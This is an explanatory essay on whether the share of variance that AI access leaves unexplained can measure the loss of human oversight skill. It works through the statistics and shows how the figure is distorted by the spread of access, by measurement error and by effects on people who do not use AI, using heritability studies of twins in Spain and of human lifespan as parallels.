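# Variance shares as a measure of AI-driven loss of human judgment: what they can and cannot show

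## The worry about lost judgment and the proposed measure

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people watch what an AI system does, check its output, and correct or stop it when it goes wrong. Law and company policy rely heavily on it. The European Union's AI Act requires it for "high-risk" systems, which include many of the systems that employers, schools, lenders and police forces use. Under Article 14, providers must build these systems so that an overseer can understand their limits, detect anomalies, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them (automation bias), interpret their output correctly, override it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority".

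These duties do not apply yet. Under Article 113, they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices and machinery. The National Law Review reported that an amendment this July moved the first date back from August 2026. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 contains a test of competence, or a duty to check whether an overseer who was competent last year still is. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams that need to show their overseers are competent tend to point to an organisational chart. The *Preliminary Report* (2026) of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI lists as a gap in AI governance that human oversight is not yet a measurable requirement.

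### Why oversight takes skill

An oversight-relevant skill is an ability a person needs to check AI's work. The main ones are finding errors in work that looks finished, diagnosing a problem without help, and knowing when to overrule the AI. A lawyer who reviews contracts drafted by AI needs all of them. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* asks when a lawyer who has spent two years reviewing such contracts instead of writing them would lose the feel for a strategic omission. Omissions are hard to catch because nothing on the page marks them, so the reviewer has to know what should be there.

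People get that knowledge by doing the work that AI takes over. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. As an automated system does more, its operator's skills fade, and the operator becomes less ready for the rare moment when the system fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends the argument to AI agents, systems that work through many steps on their own. An agent produces plans and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them, so the overseer falls back on shortcuts. Experienced programmers, for example, treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its automated tests. Meanwhile, the agent does the tasks that would have kept their own knowledge fresh. Developers often train AI systems on people's approvals, so if tired overseers approve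 whatever reads smoothly, training can push the systems towards producing more of it.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines and autocomplete. They argue that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise in the middle of a running plan. They also cite users' own accounts of mental fatigue and early recordings of brain activity, but neither measures whether people miss more errors than before. Their answer to another objection, that better explanations and logs will make up for lost skill, seems stronger. An explanation can be wrong, and judging it takes the ability that has supposedly faded.

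There is better evidence that people worry about losing skills to AI than that they have lost them. In June 2026, Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reported a survey of US health-care workers in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians were worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which reviews the field evidence, finds only one contested observational study of colonoscopy, a precedent from aviation, and a set of small or correlational findings, while a large body of results from earlier technologies points the other way. Surveys also link heavier AI use with lower critical-thinking scores. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites them but rightly warns that such evidence "does not establish skill decline", since people who find a task hard may turn to AI more often.

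AI use may not always weaken judgment. The University of Bath's *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully* (2026) describes theoretical work on managers by Dirk Lindebaum and colleagues. They expect judgment to weaken when managers under time pressure use AI as a shortcut, but to sharpen when managers must justify their decisions and use AI to test their own reasoning.

### Four things that people confuse

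Talk of "losing skills to AI" runs together several conditions that call for different remedies.

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026), a paper on medical training, calls it "a regression through disuse". Deskilling is older than current AI. In 2018 Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues described accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade and, once it was gone, had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

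A trainee who has let AI do the task from the start has no skill to lose. Tsim and colleagues call this failure to acquire a skill never-skilling. They also describe mis-skilling, in which a learner picks up a flawed version of the skill and believes it is correct. Never-skilling can leave a profession without competent overseers, just as deskilling can, but a study that follows experienced staff will not find it, because it happens to the people who come after them.

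People may also rely on AI while it is present without losing their own skill. A radiologist may accept the software's reading of the hundredth scan without checking it because the software was right about the first ninety-nine, yet still read scans well with the software off. The World Economic Forum's article cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots' error rates reached about 55%, even though they had the information they needed to catch an automated system's mistake in front of them. Those pilots had stopped looking at their instruments, but they had not necessarily forgotten how to read them.

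Internalized deskilling is a loss of skill that remains when the AI is gone and that practice does not quickly repair. A translator who fumbles for a day without AI and then works as well as ever is only rusty. If, after several weeks of practice, she still misses mistranslations that she would once have caught, the loss is internalized. Internalized loss matters most for oversight because an employer can deal with rust by scheduling some practice, but an internalized loss leaves nobody able to step in when the system fails.

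To tell these conditions apart, an investigator has to distinguish AI access from access at test. AI access is whether a person can use AI in ordinary work or study over a stated period, such as the past year. Access at test is whether the person may use AI during a test of the skill. An unaided test is one taken without AI. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), a model of how firms should invest in workers' skills, describes a workplace version of the unaided test, in which the firm holds some tasks back from AI and sees how well the worker does them alone.

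People's ratings of their own ability are no substitute for measuring it. Tsim and colleagues cite research in which people who relied more on AI became worse at detecting its errors but no less confident. They also cite a study of 157 first-year medical students in which 95% to 98%, depending on the task, overestimated their performance with simulated patients.

### The calls for tracking

In 2026 several authors and institutions called for monitoring such losses across whole populations. The most developed proposal concerns children. In May the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, published *Is it time to measure cognitive stunting?* (2026), an essay by the leader of its task force on AI and education. The essay coins the term "cognitive stunting" for what may happen when children hand their thinking to AI before they have learned to do it themselves, which is never-skilling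 in the vocabulary above. It rejects the term "cognitive decline" because children can't lose an ability they never learned.

The proposal is modelled on the growth chart. American paediatricians have compared children's height and weight with norms for their age since 1977, and they treat a low reading as a reason to look further, not as a diagnosis. The essay asks the US Congress to look into whether something similar is feasible for thinking skills. It leaves open what the counterpart of height-for-age would be and whether existing instruments would do, such as the NIH Toolbox, a set of tests with age norms for people from 7 to over 85. It also leaves open whether a running study could take on the job, such as the one that follows the brain development of more than 10,000 American adolescents, and how to separate the effect of AI from that of social media, lack of sleep or lack of exercise.

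For adults the calls are less specific. The World Economic Forum's article recommends that organisations ask whether the overseer "could still do the job without the AI". Turner (2026), in *AI doesn't need to replace humans to weaken human capability*, reports Vishal Kapoor's similar argument that organisations should measure whether their people can still reason without AI. The UN panel objects that existing evidence on AI's effects on people consists of snapshots and misses "the cumulative trajectory". Jacob Sherson, a researcher on combining human and machine intelligence, told Communications of the ACM that deskilling "will be visible only in hindsight". If that is right, measurement has to begin before the damage is obvious, because nobody can later test what people could do in 2026.

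Existing statistics do not measure the loss of judgment. Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi (2026), in *Becoming The Man Without Qualities?*, follow the US labour market from 2011 to 2025 with a large database of occupations, but the data describe the capabilities that jobs require, and a job can still require a skill that its holders have lost.

### Variance, with eight invented scores

The measure proposed for a tracking programme to publish is a share of variance. In an invented example, eight auditors working without AI each read a report containing 20 planted errors. The four who have had AI access at work for the past year find 7, 9, 11 and 13 errors. The four who have not had access find 11, 13, 15 and 17.

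The average of all eight scores is 12. Variance measures how widely scores spread around their average. To calculate it, we square each score's distance from 12 and average the squares. The squares add up to 72, so the variance is 72 ÷ 8 = 9. Its square root, 3, is the standard deviation (SD), which is in the same unit as the scores and shows roughly how far a typical person is from the average. Researchers usually express differences between groups in SDs, because a gap of 4 points is large when the SD is 3 but trivial when it is 30.

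The auditors with AI access average 10 and those without average 14. If every auditor had scored exactly their group's average, there would be four 10s and four 14s, and the variance would be 4. Differences in access therefore account for 4 of the 9 units of variance, or 44%, which is called the explained share, or R². The other 5 units, or 56%, are the unexplained share, which comes from differences between auditors with the same access.

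In statistics, "explained" means that knowing a person's access to AI improves the guess about their score by a certain amount. It does not mean that access caused the difference; the weaker auditors may have been the ones who asked for AI.

Heritability, a much older quantity, has the same form. It is the fraction of a trait's variance in one population that genetic differences account for. If genetic differences accounted for 4 of the 9 units among these auditors, the heritability of error-finding in the group would be 44%. That figure would describe the group as a whole and would not mean that 44% of any auditor's score came from genes.

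### The metric and its tempting reading

The metric applies this arithmetic to a large population, over and over. In each period, say each year, a monitoring body tests a sample of people on an oversight-relevant skill and records each person's AI access. It then fits a regression, which finds the straight-line rule that best predicts skill from access:

score = a + b × access + residual

With access coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no, the eight auditors give a = 14 and b = −4. The residual is whatever the rule gets wrong about a particular person. The body then reports

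unexplained share = variance of the residuals ÷ variance of the scores = 1 − R²

and compares the figure with those of earlier years. Access could equally be hours of AI use per week, and the formula would stay the same. The definition leaves open whether people may use AI at the test, but a body that is looking for lost skill would naturally choose an unaided one.

The measure is attractive because it would give a regulator one number to watch. It would not require an agreed pass mark or norms like those behind a growth chart. The units cancel when one variance is divided by another, so the result is a percentage for both auditors and radiologists, however different their tests are.

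*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) also gives a theoretical reason to look beyond averages. In its mathematical model, people choose between working alone and working with AI, and skills fade without practice. Those who work alone end up systematically more skilled than those who use AI, but the population's average skill does not reveal this split. The paper suggests measuring AI use and unaided skill across a population at one time, which are the same data that would be needed to calculate the unexplained share.

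Even so, no known monitoring programme reports an unexplained share, and researchers who want to measure dependence on AI have proposed other measures. Di Santi (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human–AI Systems*, defines an amplification index and a dependency ratio, meant to separate AI use that preserves expertise from AI use that replaces it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) calls the rigorous measurement of deskilling "an open question" and proposes a "skilling effect", which is the change that past assistance causes in how well people decide without assistance. A negative value suggests deskilling. Unlike a variance share, the skilling effect concerns both cause and the level of skill.

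It is nonetheless natural to read the unexplained share as a measure of how much judgment people have kept. If AI access explains little of the difference between people's skills, it seems that their judgment must still be their own. On this reading, the auditors' 56% means that a little over half of their judgment is independent of AI, a rise to 80% next year would be good news, and a steady fall would be the warning sign that people calling for tracking want to catch.

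The arithmetic does not support that assurance. The 5 leftover units in the example are differences among people with the same access, which could come from schooling, years on the job, a bad night's sleep or an ambiguous test question. They may also include independent judgment, but the calculation cannot separate it from the rest. In the coevolution model, when simulated workers switch in and out of AI use frequently, the link between AI use and skill stays weak because nobody remains a user or a non-user long enough for the two groups' skills to diverge. The unexplained share in such a population would be high even if everyone's skill had fallen.

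## How the share is calculated and what makes it move

The explained share depends on how much skill people with AI have lost, how many people have AI, and how much people's skill varies for other reasons. A regulator cares about the lost skill, but the share changes just as readily when more people get AI or when the other differences in skill grow or shrink.

### From a gap in skill to a share

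Suppose that everyone takes an unaided test and that their scores follow this rule:

skill = average − δ × access + everything else

This is the earlier regression, with access still coded as 1 or 0 and −δ as the slope. The average is for people without access, and δ (delta) is how many points lower the average is for people with access. "Everything else" covers differences among people with the same access, such as talent or schooling. It averages zero and has the same variance, σ², in both groups. The arithmetic is the same whether or not AI caused the gap.

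Let p be the fraction of people with access. The 0s and 1s that record access then average p. A person with access is 1 − p above that average and a person without it is p below, so the variance of access is

p(1−p)² + (1−p)p² = p(1−p)

Multiplying access by δ multiplies its variance by δ². Access therefore contributes p(1−p)δ² to the variance of skill, and everything else, being unrelated to access, adds its own σ² on top. This gives

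explained share = p(1−p)δ² / (p(1−p)δ² + σ²)

For the eight auditors, p is ½, δ is 4 and σ² is 5. The top of the fraction is ¼ × 16 = 4 and the bottom is 4 + 5 = 9, which gives the same 44% as before.

The share also depends on which groups are pooled. In *So you think you can heritable?*, the blogger dynomight imagines two islands whose people differ in one gene, with everyone on the same island having the same version. Average height is 150 cm on one island and 160 cm on the other, with a standard deviation of 5 cm on each. The gene explains none of the variance within either island, but it explains 50% when the islands are pooled in equal numbers, because the difference between the islands adds a variance of ¼ × 10² = 25 to the 5² = 25 within them. Likewise, if everyone at one firm uses AI and nobody at another does, AI use explains none of the variance within either firm, however large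 the difference between them.

In SDs, the gap is d = δ/σ. The SD in question is the one among people with the same access, which for the auditors is √5, or about 2.2 points, and not the 3 points for all eight together. With equal groups and σ set to 1, the formula shrinks to

explained share = d² / (d² + 4)

Luck (2020), in *Nonoverlap proportion and the representation of point-biserial variation*, derives the same result for the correlation, whose square is the explained share. Luck traces the factor p(1−p) to the habit of coding two groups as 0 and 1, and regards it as a nuisance because two studies with the same d will have different correlations if they recruited their groups in different proportions.

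If the monitoring body records hours of AI use instead of a yes or no, the variance of those hours replaces p(1−p). The blog essay *Of Variance Explained; or, Chronicles of Deaths Smoothed* (2012) works through this version. Even if the effect of an extra hour and the accuracy with which hours predict skill stay fixed, R² can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on how much people's hours vary. If everybody used AI for ten hours a week, the explained share would be zero.

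The share also depends on σ². The University of Virginia Library's *Is R-squared Useless?* demonstrates this by generating points from a known straight line and adding more and more random noise. R² falls sharply even though the line is correct throughout. If half the people in a population have AI and have lost 1 point of skill because of it, the explained share is 20% and the unexplained share is 80% when σ is 1. If the profession starts to recruit from a wider range of backgrounds and σ doubles, the same 1-point loss explains only 6% of the variance, and the unexplained share rises to 94%. If a standard curriculum halves σ instead, the loss is still 1 point but the unexplained share falls to 50%.

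### When nearly everyone has access

In this example, AI spreads while the loss per person and the other differences stay fixed. Everyone who gets access permanently loses 1 SD of skill at finding errors, enough to move an average auditor to about the 16th percentile of the old distribution.

| People with access | Explained share | Unexplained share | Change in average skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
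| 5% | 4.5% | 95.5% | −0.05 SD |
| 50% | 20% | 80% | −0.5 SD |
| 95% | 4.5% | 95.5% | −0.95 SD |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | −1 SD |

Up to the halfway point, the unexplained share falls along with average skill, so a body that treats a fall as a warning would be right. Then the number turns round. It climbs back towards 100% while skill keeps falling, and at 95% access it is exactly where it was at 5%, although the average loss is 19 times as large. When the last auditor gets AI and the loss is complete, the unexplained share is perfect. (Strictly, a regression can't estimate a slope when access doesn't vary. The best guess for everybody is the average, and all the variance is left over.)

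Variance measures how much people differ from one another, so it stays the same if everyone's judgment declines by the same amount.

Statisticians have known about this dependence for a long time. McGrath and Meyer, in *When effect sizes disagree* (2006), warned that a correlation and a difference in SDs can lead to different conclusions about the same data. De Jonge, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues, in *Can we include dichotomous variables in meta-analytic structural equation modeling?* (2026), illustrated the dependence with a disease whose sufferers differ from other people by half an SD on some scale. If 2% of people have the disease, the correlation is 0.07 and the explained share, which is its square, is 0.5%. If 25% have it, the correlation is 0.21 and the share is 4.5%. Both are highest when 50% have it, where the share is 5.9%. Babchishin and Helmus (2015) examined 109 correlations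 in real data from 60,415 people and found that they shrank as the split between groups moved away from half and half.

A table by McGrath and Meyer, reproduced by the Cambridge research unit MRC CBU, gives the difference between two groups that would keep the correlation constant as their relative sizes change. A difference of 0.80 SD between equal groups has to become 1.84 SD when one group makes up 95% of people, and 4.02 SD when it makes up 99%. The explained share is about 14% each time. So if a monitoring body found that the unexplained share stayed at 86% while access spread from half the workforce to 99% of it, the loss among users would have grown fivefold.

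A body that published p next to the share would avoid the worst of this, since readers could then work back towards the loss itself. But they would need the right formula. At 95% access, the equal-groups version would turn a true loss of 1 SD into 0.44 SD. Metsämuuronen (2026), in *General formulae for transforming Pearson's r to the scale of Cohen's d*, finds a similar problem for variables with more than two categories, such as "never", "weekly" and "daily" use. The traditional conversion assumes equal groups and can be badly wrong when they are very unequal. At 100% access no formula helps, because there is nobody without access to compare with.

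Public health researchers face the same problem with causes of disease. Rose (1985), in *Sick individuals and sick populations*, pointed out that when everyone in a population is exposed to a necessary cause, comparing sick people with healthy ones, or following people to see who falls ill, will identify only "markers of susceptibility". In a commentary on Rose's article, *Economic and social determinants of disease* (2001), Marmot gives the example of a population in which everyone has smoked the same amount. Smoking would not explain who got lung cancer, so a study would not identify it as a cause. Likewise, in a profession where everybody uses AI, a study of who misses errors would identify fatigue and poor training, but not AI use.

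Marmot also gives an example from a population that included both smokers and non-smokers, the first Whitehall study of British civil servants. Age, smoking and job level together explained only 7% of the variance in deaths from lung cancer, yet 95% of those deaths were among smokers. Most smokers do not die of lung cancer, so knowing that a civil servant smokes doesn't help much in predicting whether he will. The unexplained 93% therefore doesn't show that lung cancer deaths were mostly unrelated to smoking.

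### A tutor and a crutch with the same score

The formula squares δ, so the share doesn't show the direction of AI's effect. If half of a population has AI, 80% of the variance is unexplained whether AI raises its users' unaided skill by 1 SD or lowers it by 1 SD. The direction is given by the sign of the regression slope b.

This matters because AI does not always push unaided skill in the same direction. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They randomly assigned which students could use AI. On a test without AI straight afterwards, the students with access scored 0.28 SD higher than those without, and the estimated gain among those who used it was 0.41 SD. A week later, the students with access were still ahead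 by 0.21 SD, though that estimate is less certain.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews trials that found both positive and negative effects. In one set of trials, totaling 1,222 participants, AI help lowered people's later unaided performance by about 0.42 SD. The gain among the students who used AI was almost the same size. If half of a population used AI, the explained share would be 4.2% for the loss and 4.0% for the gain.

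Even a large explained share doesn't show that people have lost judgment, because the share also rises when they improve. The AI company Anthropic reports a trial in which programmers who had used AI averaged 50% on a later quiz, against 67% for those who had coded by hand, a difference of 0.74 SD. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, which is close to the error-finding that oversight needs. With equal groups, the explained share is 12%. Fan also describes a trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by 0.98 SD, which would make the explained share 19%. If the share were read as a measure of lost judgment, the most successful use of AI in this group of studies would rank as the most harmful.

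Most of these people were learning something new, so the trials are better evidence about never-skilling than about experts who forget. But they still show that the sign can't be assumed.

Gains and losses can also cancel out within one population. Suppose half the people have AI. Half of those use it as a tutor and gain 1 SD, and the other half let it do their work and lose 1 SD. The average effect of access is zero, so the unexplained share is 100%, even though a quarter of the population has lost 1 SD. Their losses are part of the unexplained variance, which has doubled from 1 to 2 among users.

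There are hints of such a split in real data. Contractor and Reyes read their students' chat logs and found that 61% of the users had worked with the AI, mostly by asking for explanations, while 9% had it do the work and 27% did both. The students who had it do the work handed in essays graded 1.50 SD above those of students without AI, but a week later, writing without help, they scored 0.14 SD below them. The students who had worked with the AI still led by 0.24 SD on that test. This comparison is weak because the students chose how to use the AI and the 9% is only a handful of people. Fan describes a trial with about a thousand high-school mathematics students that gives stronger evidence, because the researchers assigned the design of the tool at random. Access to a plain chatbot lowered later unaided exam scores by 17%, while a version that gave hints instead of solutions produced no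 detectable deficit. If some schools bought a tutor that helped and others bought the plain chatbot, a single figure for "AI access" would average the two effects.

### When people without AI lose skill too

Because δ is a gap between two groups, it shrinks when the people without AI also get worse. In the population where half the people have AI and have lost 1 SD of skill, the unexplained share is 80% and the average loss is 0.5 SD if the other half have lost nothing. If the other half have lost 0.5 SD, the gap falls to 0.5 SD, the unexplained share rises to 94%, and the average loss grows to 0.75 SD. If they have lost as much as the AI users, the unexplained share is 100% and the average loss is 1 SD.

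For example, a junior auditor who never uses AI still learns from senior colleagues, and if those colleagues no longer trace figures by hand, the junior has no one to copy. Office norms can also affect people who don't use AI. Once ten minutes becomes the normal time to review a report, they will have only ten minutes too, and will get less practice at careful checking.

The job market may spread the loss further. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, describes a "skill pipeline problem" in which AI reduces demand for junior developers and may give those who are hired fewer chances to learn, so fewer people become the senior developers who are supposed to check the AI's work. The paper cites payroll data in which employment of developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since late 2022, while employment of older developers at the same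 firms grew by 6% to 12%. Fan points to similar declines in junior hiring at firms that adopt AI. A monitoring body that tests working developers would miss the people who were never hired.

But these are counts of jobs, and firms have other reasons to hire fewer juniors. Evidence that AI changes people who aren't using it is thinner. Contractor and Reyes mention research suggesting that people's spoken language has shifted towards words that chatbots favour. They offer this shift as one possible reason why a detector flagged 6.6% of the text by students who were not allowed to use AI, along with cheating and detector error. Vocabulary spreads easily from person to person. We don't know whether careless checking spreads the same way, but if it does, the metric won't capture it.

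### When the loss outlasts the access

The metric links skill to recent AI access. This works for rust but works badly for internalized deskilling, because that loss can persist after people move to a job without AI.

Suppose again that half the workforce has AI and has lost 1 SD, so 80% of the variance is unexplained. The next year, half of these users move to posts without AI. People who had never used AI take their places and also lose 1 SD.

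If the loss comes only from lack of practice, the people who moved soon recover. But current users are still 1 SD below everyone else, the unexplained share is still 80%, and average skill is still down 0.5 SD.

If the loss is internalized, three-quarters of the workforce now has it, and average skill is down by 0.75 SD. But half of the people the survey records as having no access are former users who never recovered, so the gap between the recorded groups is only 0.5 SD. The lasting damage among former users also adds to the variance within the no-access group. Access therefore explains 5.3% of the variance and leaves 94.7% unexplained. This explained share is lower than it would be if the loss were not internalized, even though the average loss is greater.

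*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) gives a small example of this. People solved logic puzzles in three phases and could ask for AI help only in the second. In the last phase, those who had asked for help earlier solved 3.42 items a minute, and the others solved 3.86. People chose whether to ask, so the AI may not have caused the difference. Access to AI in the last phase could not explain any of the difference because nobody had it, so the useful information was in the record of what people had done earlier.

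That record may need to cover a longer period than a survey does. Fan cites a trial in which 120 people studied either with unrestricted chatbot use or by traditional means. On a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot group scored 11 percentage points lower. A survey that asked only about AI use in the past month could have missed the study period altogether.

Asking whether people have ever used AI, and for how long, helps with the saturation problem only for a while. ChatGPT alone has more than 900 million weekly users, according to figures that Contractor and Reyes cite, and within a generation the number of people who have ever used AI can only grow. The problem returns as that number approaches the whole population.

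### What is in the leftover

The unexplained share is the variance left over after a particular calculation, so what it contains depends on which variables the calculation includes. *Of Variance Explained* illustrates this with daily deaths in Chicago from 1987 to 2000. A smooth curve through the dates accounts for about a third of the variance, although the date itself doesn't cause deaths. A model with air pollution and temperature accounts for 27%, and adding the date raises that only to 30%. Most of what the date seemed to explain was weather and pollution. Similarly, an apparent effect of AI access may be a difference in age or type of employer, and the unexplained share may include harm from AI that the access variable doesn't capture.

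It also includes measurement error. Groen Kennisnet's *Misconceptions about the heritability* explains to breeders that a low heritability need not mean that genetic differences are small, because inaccurate recording of the trait also lowers heritability. For a test of judgment, reliability, ρ (rho), is the fraction of the variance in scores that comes from real differences in skill. The rest is random error, such as lucky guesses.

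Such error doesn't change the average gap between people with and without AI, but it spreads the scores out. In the main example at 50% access, the true variance of skill is 1.25, of which access accounts for 0.25, or 20%. On a test with a reliability of 0.6, the variance of the scores is 1.25 ÷ 0.6, or about 2.08. Access still accounts for 0.25 of it, which is now only 12%. In general,

explained share on the test = ρ × true explained share

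The unexplained share rose from 80% to 88% because the test is poor. If test scores were random, it would be 100%. A body that replaced a two-hour exercise with a short quiz to save money would probably see a similar rise, which would look like an improvement.

Errors in the record of access have a similar effect. If they are unrelated to skill, the explained share is multiplied by the square of the correlation between recorded and true access. Some of this error comes from simplification. Suppose hours of AI use follow a bell curve and the body records only whether each person is above or below the midpoint. *Artificial Dichotomization* shows that this multiplies the correlation between AI use and skill by about 0.80. The explained share falls to about 64% of its value, so 20% becomes about 13%.

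People also report their AI use inaccurately. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, 29% of the students with access had used AI to draft text, according to the logs, but only 17% reported it. Even if every student who reported drafting with AI had done so, the correlation between the reports and the logs would be about 0.71. The square of 0.71 is about 0.5, so a survey that relied on such reports would lose about half of the explained share.

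Misreporting can distort the gap in other ways if it depends on skill. When weak users are the ones who deny using AI, they lower the results of the group recorded as having no access, and the gap narrows further. When strong users deny it, the gap can look larger than it is.

Without that complication, the effects of the errors multiply. If the test has a reliability of 0.6 and the access records are as unreliable as the students' reports of drafting (0.5), a true explained share of 20% becomes 20% × 0.6 × 0.5 = 6%. The monitoring body would publish an unexplained share of 94% for a workforce in which half the people had lost one standard deviation of skill.

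## Why heritability changes when environments change

Heritability has the same form as the explained share, and researchers have estimated it in enough countries and generations to see how it changes with the environment. When a country opens its schools or brings infections under control, the heritability of schooling or lifespan changes even though people's genes do not. This is partly because the genetic and environmental shares must add up to 100%, so the genetic share grows when environmental differences shrink. A small environmental share therefore does not prove that the environment matters little, since a recent environmental change may have affected everyone.

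### How twins separate genes from environment

Many estimates of heritability come from twins. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Researchers use this difference to split the variance of a trait into three parts. A is the part that goes with genetic differences. C, the shared environment, is whatever else makes members of a family alike, such as their parents' income. E covers experiences that only one twin has, along with errors of measurement. If the total variance is 1, the expected correlations are

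identical twins: A + C

fraternal twins: ½A + C

Subtracting the fraternal-twin correlation from the identical-twin correlation leaves ½A, so heritability is twice the difference. The method assumes that families treat identical twins no more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect the trait. Researchers infer the size of C from how much twins resemble each other, without measuring any environment or having to know whether money, books or the local school made them alike.

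### A school reform in Spain

Spain's 1970 General Law on Education extended compulsory schooling to age 14, gave boys and girls the same curriculum and regulated vocational training. It first applied to pupils born in 1961. *Equality in Educational Policy and the Heritability of Educational Attainment* (Colodro-Conde, Rijsdijk and colleagues, 2015) compared twins born before and after that cut-off, using 1,271 pairs from the Murcia region.

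Among men born before 1961, the correlation in schooling was 0.88 for identical twins and 0.65 for fraternal twins. Doubling the difference gives a heritability of 46%. The researchers' full model, which fits all kinds of twins together, gives 44% for these men and 67% for men who went to school under the new law.

| | Men, before | Men, after | Women, before | Women, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
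| Genetic variance (A) | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Shared environment (C) | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Individual environment and error (E) | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Heritability | 44% | 67% | 40% | 34% |
| Primary schooling or less | 53.0% | 17.4% | 62.2% | 25.7% |

(The variances are on a statistical scale that underlies three levels of schooling, so they are not in years.)

The men's genetic variance did not change. Their heritability rose because the shared environment had almost stopped making a difference between families, so the same genetic variance of 0.57 made up a larger share of a smaller total. Over the same period, the proportion of men with primary schooling or less fell by more than 35 percentage points, which a change in genes can't have caused within a generation. Yet someone who saw only the family environment's share of the variance fall from 43% to 5% might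 conclude that environment hardly matters for how long a Spanish man stays at school. A law that keeps every child at school until 14 raises the average without adding to the differences between children.

Women lived under the same law, and the proportion of them with little schooling fell by about as much as it did among men. The total variance fell too. But the genetic and shared environmental parts shrank together, so women's heritability went from 40% to 34%, a change too small to distinguish from no change. Colodro-Conde and colleagues tentatively suggest that women may have benefited from the reform a little later than men. Someone who knew only how heritability changed in each sex would guess that the reform had affected men but not women.

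The study is small for its kind. The men's genetic variance before the reform could plausibly be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.91, and Spain's economy was growing quickly at the same time, so we can't attribute the whole change to the law. The later group also covers only six years of births. Still, the researchers had reason to expect a rise. An earlier study of Norwegian twins had found a rise among men born after 1940, when education policy became more liberal. In Estonia, known genetic variants explained more of the variation in schooling among people educated after independence from the Soviet Union.

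A much larger study later found the opposite trend. Silventoinen, Jelenkovic and colleagues (2020), in *Genetic and environmental variation in educational attainment*, pooled data on 193,518 people from 28 groups of twins in 16 countries. They expected heritability to have risen as education expanded after the Second World War. But among twins aged 30 or over in Europe, North America and Australia, it fell from 44% for those born between 1900 and 1949 to 38% for those born between 1950 and 1989. By region, it rose slightly in Europe, from 37% to 41%, but dropped from 45% to 32% in North America and Australia. The pooled figure was 27% for twins born in the 1960s and 60% for those born in the 1980s.

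Schooling itself lengthened steadily, by about half a year per decade for men and nine-tenths of a year for women. Silventoinen and colleagues subtracted this trend before they split up the variance, which was correct because they wanted to explain differences between people of the same age. But their calculation therefore left out the largest change in education in the twentieth century. A monitoring body that compared workers only with others tested in the same year would likewise miss a general decline in judgment.

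### Lifespans with and without accidents

The Spanish reform shrank the differences between environments. *Heritability of intrinsic human life span is about 50%* (Shenhar, Pridham and colleagues, *Science*, January 2026) examines a hazard that strikes at random. It divides deaths into extrinsic ones, from causes outside the body such as accidents and infections, and intrinsic ones, from ageing and age-related diseases. Most twin studies of lifespan use people born in the nineteenth or early twentieth century, when extrinsic deaths were common, and estimate heritability at 20% to 25%.

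The researchers simulated identical twins from three genetic groups that age at different speeds to show how such deaths affect the estimate. With no extrinsic deaths, the correlation between the twins' lifespans was 0.37. When they gave everyone the same additional risk of death, 0.3% a year, which is about the historical level, the correlation fell to 0.13, although the simulated genes had not changed.

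The formula for this correlation will look familiar:

correlation = variance between genetic groups ÷ (variance between groups + variance within groups)

Extrinsic deaths, such as fatal accidents, increase the variation in lifespan within each group, because one twin may die at 25 and the other at 85. They also bring the groups' averages closer together, because an accident at 25 takes more years from someone who would have reached 95 than from someone who would have reached 75. So even an exposure that is identical for everyone can hide differences that other causes would have produced.

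Real twins show the same pattern. Among Swedish twins who lived to at least 61, extrinsic mortality was about a third as high for those born in 1920–1935 as for those born in 1900–1910, and the heritability of lifespan was roughly twice as high. The researchers also fitted their models to data on Danish and Swedish twins and on American siblings of centenarians. With extrinsic deaths set to zero, they estimated heritability at about 50%, or 55% when they counted everyone who reached age 15.

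The blogger dynomight, who devised the two-islands example, argues in *Heritability of human life span is about 50% when heritability is redefined* that 50% is an estimate of a different quantity, not a better estimate of the same one. Heritability describes an actual population, some of whose members die in car crashes, so those deaths are not a "confounding factor" that obscures the true heritability of lifespan. Removing them gives the heritability for a hypothetical population. Updating old data could justify lowering extrinsic deaths to today's level, but not to zero. Reading the paper's own curves at roughly today's level, dynomight gets about 40%.

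A second difficulty is that Shenhar and colleagues' model gives everyone the same extrinsic risk, but some families may be more prone than others to fatal infections or reckless driving. *Omitted familial extrinsic risk inflates inferred intrinsic lifespan heritability* (2026) simulates populations in which this tendency is partly genetic, then fits a model that ignores it. The model attributes the family pattern in deaths from outside causes to ageing, which makes the heritability estimate about 9 percentage points too high. Under other plausible assumptions the error ranges from about 3 to 19 points, and it could reverse if people prone to dying of outside causes also aged more slowly. The size of the error also depends on the fitting method. The simulations make the *Science* paper's margin of error of one percentage point look far too narrow, though they don't settle what the right figure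 is.

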